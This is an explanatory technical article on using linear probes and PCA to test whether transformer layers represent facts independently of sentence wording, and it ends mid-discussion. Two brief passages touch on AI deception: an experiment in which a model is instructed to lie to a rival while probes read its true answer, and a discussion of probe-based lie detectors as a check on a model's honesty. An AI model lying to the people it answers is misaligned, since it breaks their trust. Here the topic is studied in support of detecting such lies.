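# Testing whether a transformer's hidden layers represent a fact independently of its sentence template, using PCA and probes

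## What it means to represent a fact independently of its sentence

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For each word in a sentence, it computes a list of numbers, called a vector, at every stage of the calculation, and its prediction comes from the last of these vectors. Training shapes the vectors, and no engineer decides what their numbers stand for, so interpretability researchers examine them to find out what information they hold. Some want to know whether a model represents a fact the same way when the sentence around it changes.

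Take the fact that magnesium has atomic number 12. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave models of the Llama family prompts about chemical elements in 22 sentence patterns, among them these:

- The atomic number of Mg is
- Mg's atomic number is
- What is the atomic number of Mg?

The prompts all concern one fact, but they differ in wording, word order and even the right continuation. After the first two prompts, the next word should be the number itself, while after the question a model typically starts with a word such as "The". The vectors at the end of the prompts must therefore differ in some way, or the model could not continue each one properly. If anything stays the same, it is some part of the vector that represents the fact, and it is hard to define what counts as "the same".

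### Tokens, layers and probes

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama-3.1-70B, one of Lei and Cooper's models). A layer does not replace a token's vector. It adds to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

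vector after this layer = vector after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a vector late in the stack is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Traces of the wording stay in that sum unless a later layer cancels them.

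An *activation* is the vector at one token position after one layer, and its *depth* is how far through the stack that layer is. Attention in these models runs from left to right, so an activation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The activation at "Mg" can therefore include information from the words "atomic number" in "The atomic number of Mg is", but not in "Mg's atomic number is", where they come after it. Only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt.

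To read an activation, researchers commonly use a *linear probe*. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. If the probe estimates atomic number, the score is the estimate. If it answers a yes-or-no question, a positive score means yes. The researcher fits the probe's weights to labelled examples and keeps the model frozen. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the score measures how far along it the activation lies. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. Neuroscientists had already used linear classifiers to decode brain scans, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026)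 recounts.

The probe is deliberately simple. Barez and colleagues warn that a more powerful probe may compute the answer itself from loosely related clues, and its success would then reveal little about the activation. Even a linear probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activation, not that the model uses it.

### Facts, templates and template invariance

The clearest definitions come from *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025), which trained small transformers on artificial sequences of abstract tokens. A *fact* is an ordered pair of a source and a target. In the magnesium example, the source is "Mg" and the target is "12". A *template* is whatever surrounds the pair. In English, it is a sentence pattern with slots, such as "The atomic number of [element] is [number]". In the artificial data, it is a probability distribution over filler tokens,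 plus the two positions reserved for the source and target. Two templates may therefore use the same filler and differ only in the positions of the source and target.

*Template invariance* means that a model represents a fact the same way whichever template expresses it. Researchers differ in how strictly they define this. For Behnia and colleagues, an invariant representation depends only on the fact. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, require only that the information about a feature lie in the same set of directions in every context; the rest of the activation may vary. Both definitions need a further condition, because a model that produced the same vector for every input would be invariant but represent nothing. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) therefore also requires that different meanings have distinct representations.

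### Readability, transfer and absence of the template

A report that a model represents facts "regardless of wording" may be making any of the following claims:

- *Readability*: within each template, some linear probe recovers the fact from the activations. Each template may need its own probe.
- *Transfer*: one fixed linear probe recovers the fact in every template, including templates that played no part in its training.
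- *Absence of the template*: a given fact produces the same activations in every template, so that nothing in them gives the template away.

As a toy example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and there are two elements, magnesium and aluminium, and two templates, A and B.

| Arrangement | Mg in A | Al in A | Mg in B | Al in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
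| Shared | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Template absent | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

In the flipped arrangement, a linear probe for template A can classify every sentence correctly by predicting "magnesium" when the first number is positive. A probe for template B can do the same with the opposite rule, so each probe is always wrong on the other template. Training one linear probe on both templates does not help, because the magnesium points sit at opposite corners of a square, the aluminium points sit at the other two, and no straight line separates the two elements.

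In the shared arrangement, the first number identifies the element in both templates, so a probe that ignores the second number transfers perfectly between them. The template is still encoded in the second number, which is 1 for A and −1 for B.

The template's influence has to be absent for each fact individually. If the second number is removed from the flipped arrangement, 1 and −1 occur equally often in both templates, and a probe for the template can do no better than guess. Magnesium's activation still changes sign between A and B, so a failed template probe does not by itself show that the representation is invariant.

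The same point has a general form. With two facts and two templates, the average activation for each combination splits into an overall mean and three other parts:

h = mean ± f ± t ± i

The fact part f is positive for magnesium and negative for aluminium. The template part t is positive in A and negative in B. The interaction i takes the product of those two signs, and it covers whatever is peculiar to a combination of fact and template. The difference between magnesium and aluminium is then 2(f + i) in template A and 2(f − i) in template B. The template part has dropped out of both. It can be enormous without turning the direction that separates the elements. The interaction does turn it, and when f and i are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

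α = (|f|² − |i|²) / (|f|² + |i|²)

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived this relation for shapes and colours instead of facts and templates, and showed how transfer depends on α. If a probe uses the direction from A, its error rate in B is approximately Φ(−α · d / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the two averages in B, and σ is the spread of B's activations along the probe's direction. When d is four times σ, the error rate is about 2% for an α of 1, 16% for 0.5, 50% (chance) for 0, and 98% for −1, the flipped case.

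The formula makes the test easier to pass because Yang and colleagues first re-centre the activations from the new context, which amounts to giving the probe a new threshold. A probe whose direction and threshold are both fixed can also fail because a template shifts all of that template's activations along the probe's direction, leaving the elements in the right order but on the wrong side of the threshold.

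Interactions of this kind occur in language models. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) split word activations in six models into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class and an interaction. The class could be recovered from the interaction alone far above chance, with a score of up to 0.94 for part of speech. The interaction also overlapped with the other two parts, so the right angles in the formula are an idealisation. The paper studied words and classes, but there is no obvious reason to expect facts to separate more cleanly from templates.

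Neuroscientists have found that a decoder can read information from recordings of brain cells without transferring to new conditions, and they test reading and transfer separately. As *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains, ordinary decoding trains and tests on trials from every experimental condition, whereas a test of cross-condition generalisation uses conditions left out of training. The direction that encodes a variable can also reverse between conditions. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers trained a classifier to tell from brain activity whether a participant's own position on a screen was left or right. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of prey the participant had chosen, but 0.32 for prey the participant had not chosen, well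 below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the direction had reversed.

A probe's failure to transfer from one context to another is only weak evidence that no single probe could work in both. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, and trained probes for the bit on the ally conversations only. Under one version of the instructions, a probe trained on that version was perfect on new ally conversations but scored 0.080 on rival ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A second probe, trained under a different version and then frozen, was just as good on the ally conversations and scored 0.986 on the same rival ones. A direction that transferred therefore existed, although the first probe had not found it.

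A single probe can read a fact across templates even when the activations also encode much of the wording. Saurez and colleagues write an activation as a fixed direction for the feature, multiplied by a strength that varies with context, plus a remainder orthogonal to that direction. A probe along the fixed direction is unaffected by the remainder, which may encode the entire template. They also prove that any feature a model reads out linearly must have such a context-independent subspace. But their definition of a linearly readable feature already assumes one readout that works in every context, so whether a given fact meets that condition still has to be measured.

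Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, measured something close to this independence. Their example is the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower", which mean the same thing but produce different activations. They looked for directions along which paraphrases agree, and with only 20 of them could retrieve held-out facts with 85.3% accuracy in GPT-2, a small early model. But the parts that change with wording also affected the output. In nine models, removing the coordinates that varied most between paraphrases changed the output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as removing comparable control coordinates. This is to be expected, since a model has to continue the particular sentence it was given. The claim that a representation contains no information about the template is therefore much stronger than most uses of a probe need, and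 in large models it is less plausible.

### Why the distinction matters

Researchers have proposed probes to check what a model represents as true and whether its statements match. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception, all of them linear and differing mainly in their training data. *Did you lie?* (2026) adds a probe that reads the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Such probes must work on phrasings they weren't trained on, because nobody can train a new probe for each phrasing a model will encounter. A probe that responds to phrasing would pass or flag the same statement depending on its wording.

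A statement's truth may be harder to read from the hidden layers when its wording is unfamiliar. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, inverted word order and translation, and found that the two became harder to separate as the text grew less like ordinary training text. They both trained and tested their probes on the altered statements, so their result concerns whether truth is readable in unfamiliar wording, rather than whether a probe trained on familiar wording still works there.

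Experiments on template invariance usually follow the same steps. Researchers build sentences by putting every fact into every template, so that neither predicts the other. They run the sentences through the frozen model and record the activation at a chosen token after each layer. They often reduce these vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Then they either compute a silhouette score, which indicates how tightly the activations group by fact or by template, or train a probe on some templates and test it on others. Last, they check the result against simpler explanations, for instance by training the probe on arbitrary labels, and replace parts of the activations to see whether the model's output changes.

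## Choosing the sentences and the token to read

Putting every fact into every template gives a *crossed design*, a grid with one row per fact and one column per template. Ten elements and five templates make 50 prompts.

When some combinations of fact and template are missing, a probe can score well on facts by detecting templates. Suppose magnesium appears only in template A and aluminium only in template B. With the fact part f, template part t and interaction i defined earlier, the average activation is mean + f + t + i for magnesium and mean − f − t + i for aluminium. The difference is 2(f + t), so a probe along that direction responds to the template as well as the element. It would still score perfectly on new sentences that pair elements with templates in the same way.

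A lopsided grid has a milder form of the same fault. If template A carries a share p of the magnesium sentences and 1 − p of the aluminium sentences, with template B carrying the rest, the averages differ by

2f + 2(2p − 1)t

An even split (p = 0.5) removes the template's contribution to the direction. But if t is ten times as long as f, a 55 to 45 split makes the template contribute as much as the fact. A probe trained on individual sentences can correct for this, because the template predicts the wrong label for sentences in the rarer cells. If those cells are empty, the template predicts every training label correctly, and the probe can rely on it instead of the fact.

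In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked more than one question about each name, because a single question cannot separate two effects of changing a name. In one example, they replaced the software name SLIB with JDeveloper in two questions, one about the developer (Oracle Corporation for JDeveloper) and one about the programming language (Java). For each question, they measured how far the replacement moved the model towards the correct answer for JDeveloper and away from the other answer. Half the sum of the two movements is the part that depends on what the question asks. Half the difference is a shift common to both questions, such as a general preference for "Oracle Corporation" whenever JDeveloper appears.

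With a model trained from scratch, the researcher also controls the training sentences and can leave some cells of the grid out of them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small transformer on invented biographies and divided the templates into training and evaluation sets separately for each person. Templates withheld for one person appeared in training for others. Every evaluation sentence was therefore an *unseen pairing* of a person and a template that had each appeared in training, but never together. The artificial sequences of Behnia and colleagues allow the same control. With a large pretrained model, nobody knows which cells the training text included.

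### What a full grid leaves unbalanced

Crossing separates facts from templates, but it doesn't remove misleading clues that belong to the fact itself, such as how common each answer is. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, also used invented biographies, and 13.7% of the companies in them had their headquarters in New York. Always guessing New York for a person's work city is therefore right about that often. When they scored only the first token of each answer, the best constant guess was right 37% of the time for universities, many of which share a first word, but 1.5% of the time for employers. An accuracy of 40% would be weak evidence that a layer represents a person's university but strong evidence that it represents their employer. Researchers can choose facts whose answers are equally common, or report the accuracy of the best constant guess beside the result.

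For a model's prediction loss, Zucchet and colleagues used the corresponding baseline, the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the frequency of answer a. A model that had learned only how common each answer is would have this loss. A lower loss requires some information about particular people.

Length also needs to be controlled. A template adds the same number of tokens to every fact, so crossing facts with templates accounts for template length, but a long name stays long in every template. Many of the heaviest elements have long names, such as mendelevium and rutherfordium, which a model's tokenizer is likely to split into more tokens. A probe for atomic number could then use the token count, and a transfer test would not reveal this because the names differ in length in new templates too. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by swapping only names with equal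 numbers of tokens.

The position of the source in the sentence is part of the template. Some templates should put the source early and others late, and the templates kept for testing should include both kinds. In longer texts, the order of the statements matters too. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) uses biographies of 400 invented people, each with four statements written in all 24 possible orders. Across the resulting 9,600 biographies, each attribute appears equally often in each position.

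Results can also depend on an invisible token. Some models are designed to receive a special marker at the start of every text, which software may add or leave out. Chen and colleagues tested how well the activation changes from swapping a name in some questions could predict the effect of the same swap in another question. On Gemma-2-2B, using these changes reduced the prediction error by at most 22% without the marker and by at least 58% with it. Comparisons across templates or models should therefore treat the marker consistently.

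### What each position can contain

"The same position" can mean the same index, such as the fifth token, or the same role, such as the source. The two come apart as soon as the template changes. In the magnesium prompts, counting each word, the "'s" and the question mark as one token:

| Prompt | Fifth token | Place of the source | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic number of Mg is | Mg | 5th | is |
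| Mg's atomic number is | is | 1st | is |
| What is the atomic number of Mg? | number | 7th | ? |

A probe that always reads the fifth token would read an element's name in one template, a verb in another and a noun in a third. Researchers therefore choose a role, such as the element's name, and find its position in each prompt. To match longer spans between differently worded questions, Chen and colleagues either stretched the span from the name to the end of one question to fit the other, or copied the name's tokens across one by one.

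**The source token.** The activation at "Mg" starts as that token's embedding. A probe can therefore identify the element there in any template before the model has recalled anything about it, so a test at this position needs to distinguish the element's name from facts about it. Arbitrary facts help because they can't be inferred from the name.

A second difficulty is that left-to-right attention makes the activation at "Mg" identical in every layer for "Mg's atomic number is" and "Mg's place in the periodic table is", because the words that differ come later. The architecture guarantees this match, so it is not evidence about how the model represents facts. A useful test at "Mg" needs templates whose wording differs before that token.

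When a name has several tokens, researchers usually read the last one. According to earlier work that Zucchet and colleagues summarise, the first attention layer combines the parts of the name at that token, and the MLPs then add stored attributes of the person. A late attention layer moves the requested attribute to where the model needs it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) tested the MLP step in GPT-2. Replacing the activations at the subject with those from earlier layers reduced the rate at which attention extracted the right attribute by up to half. The last token of the name is therefore a good place to look for stored attributes, but the model may hold several there before selecting the relevant one.

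The activation at the **last prompt token** can draw on the whole prompt, but its contents are partly preparation for the next token. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the model produces the next token from this activation. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several correct answers and found that the last token gathers recalled information in the final layers, promoting all the answers but favouring the one due next. Two different facts with the answer "12" may therefore have similar activations here, and one fact can have different activations when its templates call for different next words.

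*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that the training objective rewards next-token prediction and does nothing directly to make this activation a summary of the sentence. One remedy it describes is PromptEOL, which places the sentence in a prompt asking for its meaning in one word and reads the activation at the end. Another is to end every prompt with the same cue. In Chen and colleagues' example, a line reading "Answer:" follows the question, so the last token and the kind of continuation stay the same while the question varies.

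Averaging the activations of all tokens avoids relying on the last one, but it mixes in the input embedding of every template word. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, compared averaging with reading the last token in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, using probes that distinguished rhetorical questions from genuine ones. With a probe along the difference between the two class means, both methods scored about 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers, where chance is 0.5. In deeper layers, the last token generally did better, at about 0.8. Averaging also gave less stable results from layer to layer on the longer texts. Rhetorical intent is a property of a whole passage, so the last token's advantage may not carry over to a fact about one word in it.

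**The answer token.** If the prompt contains the answer, as in "The atomic number of Mg is 12", the activation at "12" includes that token's embedding, so a probe can read the target from it even if the model never learned the fact. Researchers studying recall therefore read an earlier token. The answer token is more useful for testing whether the model treats the completed statement as true, because activations at earlier tokens cannot depend on which answer the prompt gives.

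**Closing punctuation.** By the full stop, the model has processed the whole statement, and the full stop's starting vector is the same in every declarative template. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) also describes commas and full stops as points where models can summarize the phrases before them. In stories about several people's moods, replacing activations at the commas alone reduced performance by 37%, compared with 38% for replacing those at the phrases before them.

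Models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 still performed well when the activations in layers 7 to 11 were set to zero everywhere except at full stops and question marks. Keeping only the punctuation activations was sufficient in DeepSeek's first and last layers, and in Gemma's layers 12, 15 and 17. If a probe fails at a full stop, the model may therefore keep the information elsewhere. A statement and a question also end in different punctuation marks, which have different starting vectors.

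### When an attribute becomes readable from a name

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment shows how training determines which of these positions hold a fact. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew the attributes independently at random, except for the work city, which was set by the employer. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence came from a pool of about 50 templates.

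They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had seen only biographies of the people in the test group, so it had to retrieve each answer from what it had learned from those biographies.

In the basic condition, each person had one biography, which gave the attributes in the same order every time and the full name only at the start. When completing these biographies, the model predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy was 33% on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes over the data.

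To find where the model held the attributes, Allen-Zhu and Li read the final layer at six positions in each biography. Each position was the token just before an attribute, often a preposition such as "at". There, a linear probe predicted the first token of every attribute still to come. They froze the model except for a small trainable adjustment to its starting vectors, so the probes are "nearly linear" rather than strictly linear.

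In the basic condition, accuracy for the employer stayed near 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to 99.5%. The model could predict the employer after reading the person's birth date, birth city, university and major, but not from the person's name alone. When the model prepares to predict the next word, its hidden state can also contain facts that appear later in the text. Accuracy for the work city was 69.1% just before the employer's name, a whole sentence early, compared with 13.0% one token before that. The model was about to name the employer, and the employer determined the city.

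The researchers then varied the training biographies. The table gives probe accuracy for the birth city at the first position, before the text has stated any attribute, and question-answering accuracy averaged over all six attributes. Always guessing the most common birth city would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Training biographies per person | Birth city at first position | Questions answered |
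|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled order | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| One wording in five shuffled orders | 58.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 100% | 96.6% |

The second row seems to contradict the pattern, since the city became easier to read while the answers got worse. The position of the probe accounts for most of this. After shuffling, the birth city is the very next attribute in one biography out of six, and there the model is already preparing to write it. Among biographies that have not yet stated the city, the share in which it comes next rises to one in five at the second position, one in four at the third, and so on. If the city were readable only just before it appeared, and the probe otherwise made the best constant guess, its accuracy would closely match the measured values:

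| Attributes already stated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy (%) | 18.8 | 22.0 | 26.9 | 35.0 | 51.3 | 100 |
| Measured accuracy (%) | 19.2 | 22.9 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 53.3 | 100 |

One shuffled biography therefore barely attached the city to the name. With five orders, the same calculation leaves the city readable in about half of the biographies where the city does not come next. An average over mixed prompts can hide this difference, so it helps to report last-token results separately according to whether the answer comes next.

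For their second kind of probe, Allen-Zhu and Li removed the biography and gave the model only a person's full name between a starting and an ending token. They trained a linear classifier on the final-layer activation at the ending token, again with a small adjustment to the starting vectors. The probe's accuracy on these name-only prompts closely followed question-answering accuracy across the training conditions. When a probe could read an attribute from the name alone, the model could usually answer questions about that attribute after fine-tuning.

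### Why varied wording helps

Training adjusts the model to predict each attribute from everything to its left. In the basic condition, the words before a person's employer never change, so any distinctive combination of them identifies the employer, and training does not favour the name over the other words. Rewording makes many of those combinations unreliable, but it leaves the earlier attributes in place, so a model can still learn that someone with a certain birthday and degree works at a certain company.

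Shuffling removes that shortcut too. Sometimes the employer comes first and at other times different attributes precede it, so the name is the only clue that is always present. In the results above, five orders of a single wording helped more than five wordings in a single order. Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped, raising first-position accuracy for the birth city from 44.6% to 100% with five wordings in a fixed order.

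In a further test that supports this account, Allen-Zhu and Li grouped the sentences in fixed-order pairs (birth date before birth city, university before major, employer before work city) and shuffled only the pairs. Probes predicted the second attribute of a pair much better once the first had appeared. Within these pairs, the model had linked one attribute to the other as well as to the name.

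Varied biographies of some people can help a model answer questions about others. The researchers added 100,000 new people, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned on questions about this new group. Accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although they still had the same single shuffled biography each. The model must therefore have learned a way of storing attributes from the new biographies that it also applied to the original people.

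Zucchet and colleagues found a likely mechanism by tracking a model through training. The model first learned how common each answer was, then stopped improving for a while before learning about individuals. During this plateau, attention to the name increased at the point where the model predicts an attribute. When they trained a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Once attention connects that point to the name, training on a wrong prediction can correct what the model stores at the name. Before that, the correction spreads over irrelevant words.

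### Long biographies and short questions

A later experiment examined the same failure in a model that already knew English. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, presented at a Japanese language-processing conference in March 2026, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on biographies of 10,000 invented people, always in the same order, and on questions about half of them. They trained one model on the biographies first and the questions afterwards (two-stage training), and another on both together (mixed training). Both models completed about 97% of the biography attributes correctly, but accuracy on questions about the other half of the people was 35.9% after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training.

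| Attribute, in biography order | Two-stage | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |

After two-stage training, accuracy fell steadily from the first attribute to the fifth. It then rose for the last attribute, blood type, but this rise is less impressive because there are only eight blood types, so a random guess is right one time in eight.

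The researchers probed for the first token of the person's job, using three kinds of prompt: the full biography up to the job, a short statement with only the name and the words introducing the job, and a question. They trained one probe on biographies and another on questions. They compared a single probe's accuracy on questions and biographies, which indicates whether the activations differ. They also compared the two probes' accuracy on the same activations, which indicates whether each format needs its own readout.

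With full biographies, the first gap was much larger after two-stage training than after mixed training, while the second was fairly small in both. With short statements, the first gap shrank to under 10 percentage points and the second nearly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mismatch comes mainly from how long the biography is, or how far the attribute is from its start, and much less from the difference between a statement and a question.

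A small gap can also mean that both accuracies are low. The longer version of the paper, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), reports that the question probe did poorly on questions after two-stage training. Since the gap was under 10 points, the probe did little better on the short statements. Removing the earlier sentences had made the job about as hard to read from a statement as from a question, so the small gap does not show that the model represented the fact well in both formats.

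In the longer version, the researchers also tested which parts of the long biography the model used. They trained classifiers on four inputs: the name alone, the name with the words introducing the attribute, the full preceding text, and that text without the introducing words. For the job, the classifier given the name and introducing words reached 81.6% of the full-text accuracy after mixed training, but 47.8% after two-stage training. The model trained in two stages depended much more on the earlier sentences, which are absent from a question. Results were similar for Pythia (2.8B) and Qwen-3 (4B).

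These results favour missing content over length as the explanation, but the full biography is longer than the short statement and also contains more clues. Adding unrelated sentences before the short statement to match the biography's length would test whether length alone explains the difference.

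## Reducing the activations with PCA

With the sentences and the token chosen, each layer yields one activation per sentence, and each activation is a long list: 2,048 numbers in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 5,120 in Llama 2 13B. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces that list with a much shorter one. It finds the direction along which the activations are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first few of these directions become the new axes. For one layer, the steps are:

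1. Stack the n activations as the rows of a table X, with d columns.
2. Compute the average activation m and subtract it from every row.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the result, X − m = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the directions, called components, and S holds a singular value s for each, from largest to smallest.
4. Keep the first k columns of V and make them the rows of a matrix W.
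5. Replace each activation x by z = W(x − m), a list of k numbers.

The variance of the activations is their average squared distance from m, and component j accounts for a fraction s_j² / Σs² of it. PCA uses no labels, so the facts and templates affect the principal directions only through the variance they cause.

PCA loses information only when k, the number of components kept, is smaller than the number of dimensions the activations span. Fifty centred activations span at most 49 dimensions, so 49 components reproduce every distance between them exactly.

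The main reason to reduce the activations is that experiments often have fewer sentences than dimensions. A linear probe with 2,048 weights can fit almost any labels on 50 sentences, even random ones, so a good fit on those sentences doesn't show that the activations encode the labels. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether the model was about to refuse a question or answer it wrongly. One subset had 393 questions, with about 314 available for training at a time. That is 0.15 questions per weight in the full space, but about 19 after a reduction to 16 components. Yao and colleagues, in their study of rhetorical questions, also give numerical stability as a reason. Distances also take less computation after the reduction. A silhouette score uses the distance between every pair of sentences, about half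 a million distances for 1,000 sentences, and each is computed from k components instead of d dimensions.

### Mapping a probe back to the full space

A probe trained on the short lists is also a probe on the original activations. Substituting the definition of z into its score gives

w_z · z + b = w_z · W(x − m) + b = (Wᵀw_z) · x + b − (Wᵀw_z) · m

The equivalent probe on the original activations therefore has weights w_x = Wᵀw_z and constant b_x = b − w_x · m. It gives each activation the same score as the probe trained on the PCA coordinates, and it puts no weight on the directions PCA discarded.

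Yao and colleagues needed this mapping to compare probes trained on two datasets, each with its own PCA. The third component of one PCA need not resemble the third component of another, and the sign of each component is arbitrary. In their data, components with the same rank had an average cosine close to zero at every layer, so comparing the short weight lists would have been meaningless.

Some researchers divide each of the d activation dimensions by its standard deviation σ_i before applying PCA. Mapping the probe's weights back to the original activation space then also requires dividing weight i of Wᵀw_z by σ_i. Kazei made this correction before adding the probe's direction to the model's activations, because the model's later computations use activations at their original scale.

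### When the template fills the first component

PCA ranks directions by spread, and wording can cause much more spread than facts do. Suppose the template shifts an activation by 3 or −3 along one axis, and the fact shifts it by 1 or −1 along another:

| Sentence | Template axis | Fact axis |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium in A | 3 | 1 |
| Aluminium in A | 3 | −1 |
| Magnesium in B | −3 | 1 |
| Aluminium in B | −3 | −1 |

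This is the "shared" arrangement from the first section with a larger template part, so a probe that reads the fact axis still transfers perfectly. The variance is 9 along the template axis and 1 along the fact axis, so the first component is the template axis and holds 90% of the variance. If the researcher keeps only that component, magnesium and aluminium coincide at 3 in template A and at −3 in template B, so no probe can tell them apart. A plot would show one cluster per template, although the model represents the fact the same way in both.

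Keeping a second component solves the toy problem. With more templates, the fact can appear in a much later component, because the averages of T templates can span T − 1 directions. With the 22 templates that Lei and Cooper used, as many as 21 template components could come before the first one that concerns the element.

A case study in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence that a leading component can carry form. Removing the top component at layer 12 mainly changed the format of a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, so that the model answered directly. Removing the top three changed the response more deeply, and the model began to assess each option in turn. A single case is weak evidence of how common this is.

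Subtracting each template's average before PCA fixes the problem in the example. All values on the template axis become 0 and those on the fact axis stay at 1 and −1, so the first component now holds all the variance and separates the elements.

Subtracting each template's average assumes that every template contains the same balance of facts. Suppose 80% of the sentences in A are about magnesium, but only 20% of those in B. The averages on the fact axis are then 0.6 and −0.6. After subtraction, magnesium lies at 0.4 in A and at 1.6 in B, although its value on that axis was the same in both before. If A contained only magnesium, the subtraction would erase the fact from A.

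Centring also limits a transfer test to templates whose average activation is known. To centre a new template, the researcher needs a batch of sentences in it, with the same balance of facts as the other templates. These sentences do not need labels, but a single sentence in unfamiliar wording cannot be centred. Yang and colleagues accepted a similar limit when they re-centred activations from a new context.

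Centring does not help with interactions either. In the flipped arrangement, where magnesium is positive in template A and negative in template B, each template's average is already zero on the axis that encodes the element, so subtracting it leaves the reversal unchanged.

### Very large activations

In some models, a few very large activations dominate PCA regardless of what the sentences are about. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in a few fixed dimensions and at particular tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743 at the first word. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur at the first word and at a full stop or line break. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in models whose activations grow gradually from layer to layer.

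Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance this accounts for. Using all the tokens in a collection of Wikipedia articles, they found that the first component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models:

| Model | Share held by the first component |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
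| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

Leaving out the first token of each text cut the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it remained at 99.7%.

A test of template invariance usually reads one token per sentence, and in a minority of prompts that token comes first. If the software adds no start marker, the activation at "Mg" may contain the enormous values in "Mg's atomic number is" but not in "The atomic number of Mg is". The first component would then separate the templates for a reason unrelated to magnesium. Adding a start marker before every prompt ensures that "Mg" is never the first token. Anyone reading activations at the closing full stop should check for the same problem.

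One remedy is to remove the first component v₁ from every activation:

x′ = x − v₁(v₁ · (x − m))

Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions, and added it back afterwards. Removing it may lose little information about any particular sentence, because *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once such an activation appears in Qwen3-4B, its direction stays almost the same across inputs and through the following layers. But a first component can also reflect the template, the fact or a mixture of the two, so a researcher should check which sentences it separates before discarding it.

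Another option is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation before PCA, as Kazei did. This prevents two dimensions from dominating just because of their scale, but it also magnifies dimensions that hardly vary.

Large activations also make a high percentage of retained variance uninformative. If the first component holds a share w₁ and the kept components together hold a share R, the share of everything else that survives is

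(R − w₁) / (1 − w₁)

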